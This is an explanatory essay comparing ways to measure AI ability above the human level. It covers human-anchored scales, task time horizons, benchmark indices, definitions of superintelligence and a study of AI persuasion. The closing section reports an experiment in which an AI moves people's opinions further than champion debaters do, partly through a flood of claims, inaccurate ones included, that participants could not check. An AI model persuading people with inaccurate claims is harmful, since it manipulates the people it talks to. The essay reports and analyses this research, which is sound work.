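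The human data came from five sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning questions called ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and a set of questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States. Nearly 97,000 people took part in the main ICAR study, but most were students and about three quarters were in the United States.

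To estimate how the whole world would do on a question, Romero and colleagues gave language models the question, a description of the people who had answered it, and their success rate. They then asked the models what percentage of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting. They used five models and 27 wordings of each request.

They checked the method on groups whose results they already knew. They gave a model one subgroup's results, such as those of younger people or one country's pupils, and had it estimate the success rate of everyone tested. The last column of the table shows the error from simply assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

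| Test | Average error with a language model | Average error without one |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 percentage points | 7 points |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 13 points |

The models were clearly useful on ICAR but gained almost nothing on TIMSS, where they were worse than the simple assumption at telling which questions were harder. Their estimates followed the real order of difficulty moderately well for countries such as the United States, England and Australia, but hardly at all for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness because the method is meant to describe the whole world.

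Nobody can check the final step, from the people tested to all of humanity, because no representative sample of humanity has taken these tests. The language models' estimates for this step also varied. On the TIMSS questions, one model's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual results by an average of 9 percentage points, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45.

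The questions are also much too easy to measure rare abilities. The paper's example from PISA asks for a man's walking speed, and 19% of the 15-year-olds tested got it right, which puts it at level 0.7 with a base of 10. A multiple-choice question with four options can't get past level 0.6 however hard it is, because about a quarter of people can guess the answer. The human anchor therefore depends on extrapolation long before level 10.

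Romero and colleagues also found that no single base fits every scale. The last column below extends their estimates, using the simple formula, to the level at which one living person would be expected to succeed.

| Scale | Estimated base | Level with one expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 41 |
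| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 99 |

The high ratings for spatial reasoning probably don't match what people find hard, since it is implausible that a puzzle has to reach level 99 before nearly everyone fails it. Romero and colleagues propose lowering those levels and writing harder examples. For understanding other minds, the estimate came out backwards, with more people succeeding at higher levels. They attribute this to a shortage of examples. Their idea would give AI and human abilities a common unit, but these data aren't yet enough to determine the size of that unit, even within the human range.

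### Task length in human working time

METR's time horizon also has no upper limit in principle, since a task can always be longer, but human data for long tasks are scarce. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

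METR's newest statement, from 20 November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

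The models did worse on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a long horizon on tasks that a computer can mark doesn't predict success on tasks that need judgement. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

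A doubling of the horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and suggests that going from 4 minutes to 15 may be quite a small gain, because the time a task takes humans doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for AI. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It treats each horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, and says the horizon depends on the human baseline and the kind of task.

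A horizon above the human range is hard to interpret. One could extrapolate to the threshold that Genewein and colleagues set, tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Twenty thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year would put in 400 million hours over the decade. Reaching that from a horizon of one 40-hour week would take about 23 doublings, or seven years at 3.6 months per doubling. But METR (2026) warns that different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends, and that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The time a team needs also depends on how well it can divide the work.

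The scale measures a task by the working time of people who eventually complete it. A machine with a very long horizon could replace an enormous amount of human labour. But a task that no number of people could finish has no human time, so it can't be placed on the scale.

Another approach is to compare success rates directly, since METR's testers also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures models against those testers instead of against a fixed 50% success rate. The horizon is then the task length at which people begin to do better than the model. If the model's success rate falls no faster than theirs, there may be no such length, and the horizon becomes infinite. A comment on the post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is over 800,000 years. A number that large shows that the two success curves are nearly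 parallel, and it doesn't predict what Claude could do with a very long task. The comment also suggests that testers with better incentives would have succeeded more often on long tasks, in which case the infinite horizon would disappear until models improved again.

### Linking benchmarks without people

The research group Epoch AI leaves people out of the calculation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by giving each AI model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

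Expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose every slope is 1, and a model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. Its capability is 1.4 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 2.8 units apart. If a newer model scores 80% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 1.4 units above that benchmark's difficulty and therefore 4.2 above the easy one's. The formula predicts that it would score about 98% on the easy benchmark.

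The chain can continue as long as people keep writing benchmarks that the best models partly fail. Like the chess programs' rating list, the index can show that one model is ahead of another but not where people rank. To place people on it, Epoch would need them to take the same benchmarks, and the people who do best on a chemistry benchmark are not the ones who do best on a programming one. A "human score" made from both would describe a team of specialists, and a model above it would have outscored them on this particular mix of tests.

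The index can predict a model's score on a benchmark that other models have already taken. It is little help with a new task whose difficulty nobody has measured, whereas General Scales can at least start from the wording of the question. Some forecasters also convert index scores into METR-style time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80% success, these horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. A high index score is therefore a poor guide to how long a project a model can handle alone. The gap doesn't show that the index ranks models wrongly, because real research is messier than METR's tasks.

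### Problems that nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved problems seems to avoid the difficulty of finding good enough people, because nobody has solved the problems and the human score is therefore zero. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website lists over a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them still open. UQ, a benchmark from 2025, uses 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange. AI can score above zero on this kind of test, since it solved many open problems in mathematics in 2026.

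But zero is a misleading baseline, because the list leaves out every problem people have already solved. If two equally good solvers each solve a random half of 100 problems, the second will have solved about 25 of the 50 that the first failed. On a list of those 50, the second will appear to win by 25 to nothing. A list of the second solver's failures would give the opposite result. A fairer comparison would give people and machines the same new problems, or count how many problems on the list people solve over the same period.

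What a machine's solution to an open problem shows also depends on how hard people had tried to solve it. If 1,000 people have attempted a problem and all failed, the true success rate among such people could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and many open problems have had far fewer serious attempts. A machine that solves a famous problem may have done what generations of specialists tried and failed to do, whereas one that solves an obscure problem may only have been the first to try seriously.

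Unsolved problems also have no known order of difficulty. A proof might take two pages or two thousand, and nobody knows which until someone finds it. The number of problems a machine has solved is therefore more a count of achievements than a measure of ability. It is strong evidence that the machine can go beyond what people have done in that field, but it predicts little about whether the machine will solve the next problem and almost nothing about how well it could persuade people or run a company.

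### Comparing a system with the range of human scores

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework is more cautious and isn't designed to measure ability far beyond the human range. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on each faculty with private tasks that the system can't have seen, and giving a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions and tools.

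The result is a profile that gives the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. If a system were above the median in nine faculties and far below it in memory, its profile would show both, whereas a single index would hide the weakness by averaging the scores. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

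DeepMind's sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, because the researchers want to predict performance in real situations. Romero and colleagues' world population also includes babies and people with dementia, which they admit can make the human level easier for AI to reach. A system could therefore score above the median person on Romero and colleagues' scale but below the median on DeepMind's.

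The highest result that Burnell and colleagues discuss in detail is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. This is a much higher standard than being in the top 1% of people, since hardly anyone would be in the top 1% at everything. Someone with an exceptional memory, for example, may have ordinary social skills. A system that met this standard would come close to dominance over the people in the sample, so the weights given to the faculties would hardly matter. Even so, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. A stronger test would require the system to match the best person in the sample in every faculty, but they point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

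For now the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them. Even with perfect tests, a percentile can't rise once a system has beaten everyone in the sample. A profile based on 1,000 adults would look the same for a system slightly better than the best of them as for one that could do what nobody alive can.

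## Proposed definitions of a level above the human one

A percentile stops rising once a system has beaten everyone tested, so describing a higher level requires another way to say how much better the system is. Researchers have proposed several, most of which build on or react to a scheme that Google DeepMind published in 2023.

### The top of "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system's performance on five levels and classifies the system as narrow or general.

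| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans |

A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. "Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT at Level 1 (Emerging) as of September 2023, because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a machine's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction makes no difference at Level 5, where the machine outperforms everyone.

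Level 5 doesn't specify how far a system must surpass people, however. A system that barely beats the best person is on the same level as one that is as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. The comparison is also with individuals, so a company might still outperform a Level 5 system. "Most tasks" is a weaker requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all", because a system can meet it even if people are better at nearly half of the tasks.

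*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality to replace the choice between narrow and general. An agent at the fourth level can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify agents, presents these levels as a criticism of the 2023 scheme. Finer levels of breadth would separate a system that wins 55% of tasks from one that wins 95%, but would not measure how large the wins are.

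### What a usable definition has to settle

People who disagree about whether a machine has reached some level need a definition that can settle the dispute. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, offers five criteria for judging definitions of AGI by this standard:

- Competent evaluators can turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
- It requires breadth, and nobody can change the list of domains after seeing how a system does.
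- It states whether the system has to set its own goals or may rely on people's prompts.
- It specifies what the system has to be better than.
- The same rule means the same thing years later.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. "Levels of AGI" rates high on breadth and autonomy and partial on the other three criteria, mainly because it describes what a test should be like without supplying one. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and doesn't claim that other raters would agree.

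Under the fourth criterion, "better than a human" cannot be scored until someone specifies which human is meant and what the system must do better. The same criteria apply to levels above the human one, but their definitions must also specify how much better than the human the system must be.

### Outperforming a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues describe their definition of superintelligence as similar to Level 5, but with large groups of experts in place of individuals. Within a year, the machine has to produce a better result than 20,000 experts working for ten years (200,000 person-years) with the technology of 2010.

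The standard is the best that people could achieve however they were organized, including one person working alone. Beating a badly organized group is therefore not enough. Twenty thousand experts voting on every chess move might play worse than Carlsen, so the machine would have to beat Carlsen, or the best team if one would play better than he does.

The machine wouldn't necessarily need better ideas than people. Twenty thousand copies of an expert-level AI, each running at ten times human speed, would do 200,000 person-years of work in a year. With a few more copies or slightly better coordination, they could outperform the imagined experts. Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. On Karnofsky's figures, the computers that trained a human-level AI could run about 1,500 times as many copies as this would take, though his copies are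 human-level rather than expert in every field.

The time limit is a problem for tasks that depend on slow physical processes, such as following patients for ten years. The phrase "virtually all" tasks allows exceptions, but medicine, ecology and engineering have many such tasks. On an easy task such as proofreading a page, 20,000 experts with ten years would leave no errors, so a machine could beat them only on speed.

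Nobody can run the comparison directly, but a tester could approximate it by collecting problems that many specialists had failed to solve by 2010 and seeing whether a machine solves them within a year. The conjecture about the permanent that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in 2026 comes close, since it dates from the 1970s. But probably far fewer than 20,000 people had worked on it, and one result in mathematics is weak evidence about other fields.

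The alternative test, "human obsolescence", is even harder to pass because it requires that people be able to add virtually nothing to the machine's performance. KataGo would fail it at Go, since a person who knew the ring trick could warn it in time. Genewein and colleagues set this test aside because its name is misleading and because people might be able to use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superintelligent range, which would keep making the test harder to pass.

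### Twice the gap between ordinary and top professionals

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets an explicit margin. Its researchers have largely given up the term AGI in favor of narrower milestones, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as follows:

- A *superhuman AI researcher* can fully automate AI research and chooses experiments as well as the best human researcher.
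- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is ahead of the best human researcher at an AI company by a gap "2x greater" than the one between the best researcher and the median one.
- A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by a gap "2x greater" than the one between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

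A formula in the notes shows that "2x greater" means twice as large, not three times. If the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at *s*, superintelligence starts at 3*s*, which is 2*s* above the best human.

Chess ratings roughly illustrate how this works. If the median professional is rated 2500, Carlsen, at 2804, is 304 points higher. A superintelligent player would need to be twice that far above Carlsen, at 2804 + 608 = 3412. Stockfish is rated higher than that on every list, although program and human ratings are not strictly on the same scale.

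A margin based on gaps adapts to the task. In noughts and crosses, the best players are no better than ordinary competent ones, so the gap is zero and a machine only has to draw. But in some tasks the margin may be impossible to reach. According to an old saying, the best Go players are about three stones weaker than perfect play. If the median professional is more than a stone and a half weaker than the best, even a perfect player would fall short of a margin of twice that gap.

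Most jobs have no rating system, so the AI Futures Project measures gaps in ability using standard deviations, a unit of how widely a group is spread out. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the median, and one in a thousand is more than 3.1 above it. To place an AI on this scale, the project imagines an endless supply of people drawn from the same distribution as real people, for example from parallel Earths, and asks what percentile the AI would reach among them. It then uses the bell curve to convert that percentile into standard deviations.

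If the best researcher is one in a thousand, they are 3.1 standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. The threshold for a superintelligent researcher is three times that distance, or 9.3 standard deviations. Only about one person in 10<sup>20</sup> is that far above the median, so finding one would take the combined populations of about 17 billion Earths.

### Whether the extrapolation means anything

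To estimate what such a researcher could do, the forecasting model assumes that a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median has ideas 3.7 times as valuable, and that each further 3.1 standard deviations multiplies their value by 3.7 again. At 9.3 standard deviations, the ideas would be worth 3.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 50, times as much as the median researcher's. A researcher who had discussed the model with its developers had "no idea" whether someone 9 standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better.

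One of the developers replied that growth is slower than this in practice because the model limits how good research ideas can get. Around the human range, a survey with 12 responses suggested that each standard deviation multiplies the value of ideas by about the same amount near the top as it does over the whole range from the median to the top. The developer advised taking this result with "a huge grain of salt". Even a much larger survey could check only the first third of the distance, because no people are beyond that point.

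The result also depends on how many people the best person is chosen from. The figures below use the simple version of the rule, without the model's limits.

| The best human is one in | Standard deviations above the median | Threshold | Value of ideas compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 19 times |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 51 times |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 14.3 | about 420 times |
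| 1 billion | 6.0 | 18.0 | about 2,000 times |

AI Futures Project noticed that the size and competence of a profession would affect the threshold, so for general superintelligence it defines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, if they had all trained for the job. This makes the requirement more consistent across jobs, but nobody can observe how good a few million test-takers would have become as surgeons or translators.

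Defining the threshold by percentile also makes it depend on the shape of the ability curve in a region where nobody has been measured. Suppose biology limits how good any human can be, however many Earths there are. A machine slightly above that limit would outrank every human on all of them. This would put it at the 100th percentile, which converts to an infinite number of standard deviations, so it would meet the threshold despite being barely better than the best possible human.

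The project also describes a practical test in which the system would get the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and would then have to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Employers could check whether the system does a job as well as their best people, but they would find it much harder to check whether its lead over those people is twice their lead over the median.

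This affects the forecast's timing as well as the label, because in the model better research ideas make AI improve faster. One of the project's forecasters gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of AI fully automating an AI project's coding. If the value of ideas stops multiplying somewhere above the human range, the later steps would take longer.

### A margin in standard errors

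A statistical test could avoid extrapolating from human gaps. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) ranks systems from level 0 (fixed scripts) to level 5 (superintelligence). The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by their energy use.

Chojecki's test divides tasks into families and scores each task from 0 to 1. An AI agent and a team of human experts do the same tasks under the same limits on tools and cost. The agent's margin *m* in a family is:

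*m* = (agent's average score − experts' average score) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the family and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores from task to task. The agent wins the family if *m* is at least some threshold announced in advance, such as 2. Coverage is the proportion of families it wins:

Coverage = families won / all families

Chojecki's definition requires a superintelligence to have coverage of at least 95%. It also requires the agent to reach the threshold in every family, which implies coverage of 100%. Chojecki points this out and keeps the 95% "as a reminder".

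The quantity *s*/√*n* is a standard error, which describes how uncertain the average difference is. So *m* measures how confident a tester can be that the agent is ahead. A tiny lead can pass if there are enough tasks. Suppose the agent leads by 0.01 on average and *s* is 0.1.

| Tasks in the family | Margin *m* | Result with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | fails |
| 100 | 1 | fails |
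| 400 | 2 | passes |
| 10,000 | 10 | passes |

The agent is equally good in every row. An agent that led by 0.2 on a family of five tasks would fail if *s* were 0.3, because its margin would be only 1.5. Dividing by *s* alone would remove the effect of the number of tasks, and a tester could still check separately that the lead wasn't luck. The lead is also limited if scores stop at 1, since nobody can beat experts who average 0.97 by more than 0.03.

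The agent must also meet five further conditions. It has to be cheap to run, coordinate well, keep adding tools and revising itself, and score far above level 4 on an overall index. Its rate of self-improvement must also hold steady or rise in at least 80% of families, and may fall only slightly in the rest. A machine that beat every expert team at everything but had nearly stopped improving would therefore not be a superintelligence. That seems a mistake, since a system close to the best possible performance would have little left to improve.

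Chojecki also proves a theorem that a level-3 system, or "baby AGI", will reach level 5 after using a finite amount of resources. This follows largely from the assumptions, one of which is that the agent's margin over the experts grows by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources until it reaches the threshold. For example, if the margin grows by at least 0.01 per unit, it will go from 0 to 2 within 200 units. The theorem doesn't address whether real systems improve so steadily, which is the question in dispute.

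### Speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They think a fixed list of skills is the wrong thing to measure because one could always add more. The system doesn't have to be good at everything at once, and they expect specialised systems to do better than a single general one.

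This is the only one of these proposals that explicitly includes tasks outside the human range. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do and people can't, and it would presumably qualify if it were useful. They leave open what makes a task useful, but suggest economic value or agreement within society as possible answers. The choice would affect which systems meet the definition, as does the choice of domains "of interest" in Bostrom's definition.

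They also specify neither a threshold for speed nor a way to measure it. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and passed the best existing program after about four hours. By then it had played millions of games against itself, many more than a person could play in a lifetime. AlphaZero learned much faster than a human when measured in hours, but much more slowly when measured in games. Measuring electricity or computing costs would give yet another answer.

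Goldfeder and colleagues say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own definition has a milder form of this problem. It covers any task that people can do, so a system that quickly learns twenty new tasks in a timed test might still be unable to learn the next one. Randomly sampling tasks from an agreed list would help, but someone would first have to compile that list.

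### No mistakes that people can predict

Yudkowsky has another approach, which needs no scores. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on an explanatory website he helped to found, calls an agent efficient relative to you if you can't systematically predict its errors. This has two parts:

- *Epistemic efficiency* means that you can't tell in advance which way its estimates will be wrong.
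- *Instrumental efficiency* means that its plan always serves its own goals at least as well as the best plan you can think of.

An agent that is efficient in both ways, relative to all of humanity and in all domains, is "almost surely superintelligent". It can still be wrong. In Arbital's example, it might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun. But if you could tell that its estimate would be too high, it could have used the same reasoning to lower the estimate.

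*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a much smarter machine's plans to share prices. Share prices are often wrong, but if everybody could see that a share was going to rise tomorrow, people would buy it today and the price would already have risen. Similarly, anyone who spots a flaw in the machine's plan should expect the machine to have spotted it too, and the best move it finds may be stronger than the best one they can see.

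The definition of instrumental efficiency is useful for arguments about catastrophe because it rules out stories in which people win because the machine makes an obvious blunder. The machine doesn't need a wide lead over people to meet the definition. A tie is enough, so a perfect player of noughts and crosses is instrumentally efficient at that game.

However, the epistemic part is too strict if read literally. If you have seven coins in your pocket and the machine guesses five, you know its estimate is too low. The machine is wrong because it can't see into your pocket, not because it lacks intelligence. Economists face the same difficulty with company insiders, who can sometimes predict a share price because they know something other traders don't. A fairer test would give the people and the machine the same information.

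Such a test could disprove efficiency but never establish it. Suppose people bet on whether each of 100 estimates is too high or too low. They would get about 50 right by guessing, and seldom more than 60. If they get 70 right, and can do it again with new estimates, the machine isn't efficient. If they get 50, somebody else might still find a pattern. KataGo would have looked efficient to Go players until 2022, but anyone who knows the ring trick can now predict that it will overestimate its chances.

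Plans are harder to test than estimates because the definition judges them by the machine's own goals. A strange move could be a mistake or could serve a goal nobody has recognised. In chess the goal is known, but someone testing an AI that runs a company would first have to find out what it was trying to achieve.

### Deriving general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

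He meant it as a test for AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Passing would show that a machine could match one of the greatest achievements of a single person, but not that it was better than Einstein, unless it was also faster or needed less evidence. One could make the test harder by moving the cutoff back to 1905, or repeat it with many discoveries and count how many years early the machine makes each one.

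titotal's objection to deducing relativity from a falling apple doesn't apply here, because the evidence available in 1911 was much richer. Physicists already had special relativity. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain, and mathematicians had developed the tools that Einstein would use. A machine that produced his equations and got Mercury's orbit right would clearly have passed.

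Researchers could try this test now, but they would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, including modern notes in reprinted books. If the model failed, the cause might be a lack of data rather than a lack of intelligence, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from.

The autonomy criterion matters here because a researcher who asks the machine for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time has given away the main idea. Even asking for a new theory of gravity helps the machine, since part of Einstein's achievement was seeing that one was needed. The rules would also have to limit the number of attempts, because if the machine proposed a million theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done some of the work.

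### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Comparison group | Tasks | Margin | Conditions | Can anyone run it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | every individual | most cognitive tasks | none | not fixed | only in part, since there is no agreed set of tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of coordinated experts | virtually all | better results, ten times faster | people get ten years and 2010 technology | no |
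| AI Futures Project | the best humans | virtually all cognitive tasks | twice the gap from median professional to best | a large company's resources and three months' preparation | only for skills with a good scale |
| Chojecki | teams of experts | every family in a set of tests | for example, two standard errors | same tools and cost limits | yes, once someone builds the full set of tests |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | humans | any human task, and useful ones beyond | none stated | not fixed | one task at a time |
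| Yudkowsky's efficiency | all of humanity | all domains | none, as a tie is enough | not fixed | only to disprove it |
| Hassabis's test | Einstein | one | none | no knowledge from after 1911 | yes, if the data are clean |

The proposals that are easiest to test cover the least or require the smallest margins over human performance. Hassabis's test has a clear pass mark because it concerns one known discovery, while Genewein and colleagues can't name a test that would cover virtually everything people do.

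The definitions also differ in how well they would keep their meaning over time. Genewein and colleagues' standard is fixed at the technology of 2010. The AI Futures Project imagines putting its system into the "present day", so its standard could rise, since remote jobs in 2035 may be harder than today's. The efficiency standard changes whenever somebody discovers a new flaw.

Google DeepMind wrote one of these standards and may someday want to announce that it has met it. An auditor following Aguilera Briones's recommendation would note this interest. It is a reason to have someone else certify the result, though it doesn't make the standard wrong. Chojecki describes such certification in the most detail, including hidden tasks and independent recalculation of the results.

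The same system can count as superintelligent under one of the two definitions with the most explicit margins but not under the other. A group of 25,000 copies of an AI that equals the best human expert in every field, working together smoothly at ten times human speed, would probably meet Genewein and colleagues' standard on tasks that people can divide among themselves. But no copy does any job better than the best human, so the AI Futures Project would not count the system as superintelligent unless the copies could combine their work into something of much higher quality.

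A single mind that worked at human speed and was 20 standard deviations above the median in every field would pass the AI Futures Project's threshold, even if the best human were one in a billion. Yet it would have one year to outdo 200,000 person-years of expert work. It might succeed on a problem that needs one brilliant idea, but it would run out of time writing and checking a hundred million lines of software.

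## Where AI has passed people and where it has not

Researchers can compare AI with people at a particular kind of work without first choosing among these definitions. By December 2026 they had done so for persuasion, forecasting and office work, and AI had solved mathematical problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve. AI is clearly ahead in some of these comparisons and fails every task in another.

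### The headroom prediction

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that several of these comparisons can test. They argued that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. In many other tasks, they thought, people are already close to the limit and chance causes most of the remaining errors, so AI has little room to do better.

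They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two such tasks, "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The prediction applied particularly to teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

They thought chess was different because it rewards fast calculation, which they considered irrelevant in most areas. They also admitted that they didn't know how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as a persuader's limited patience. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, which overstates the evidence in both cases.

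### AI against champion debaters

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere tested AI against skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or an AI instructed to argue with facts, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

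The researchers looked for people persuasive enough to win. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and took 87 of the best. They hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics and prepare for about eight hours on full pay. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The most persuasive member of each group won £1,000.

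| Persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what it would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the rise in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each individual's persuasiveness. The best scored 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

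AI moved opinion about 40% further than even the coached debaters did, so people were not close to the limit at this task. Whether that "greatly exceeds" human performance depends on the margin required. The AI Futures Project would require AI to lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. If the canvassers' average stands for the median professional and the coached debaters' average of 9.7 points stands for the best humans, the gap is 2.8 points and the threshold is 9.7 + (2 × 2.8) = 15.3 points. The AI falls a little short, though the uncertainty in these averages is about as large as the shortfall.

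### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write only as much as a debater would. These AIs lost their entire lead over the coached debaters.

The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong.

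In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage was in speed rather than quality. Narayanan and Kapoor had underestimated how much speed would matter, but they could fairly point out that these debaters had no tools. The chat software blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so debaters could not paste in a paragraph prepared the day before. Since the volume of facts seems to have mattered most, a team with a good library of prepared arguments might have closed much of the gap.

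The prediction was also about getting people to act against their own interests, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The fourth experiment came closer to testing this. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

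Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind, which asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often donate willingly, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Giving up a £1 bonus is an even weaker test. The experiments refute the general claim that people are near the limit of persuasion, but they do not settle the narrower prediction.

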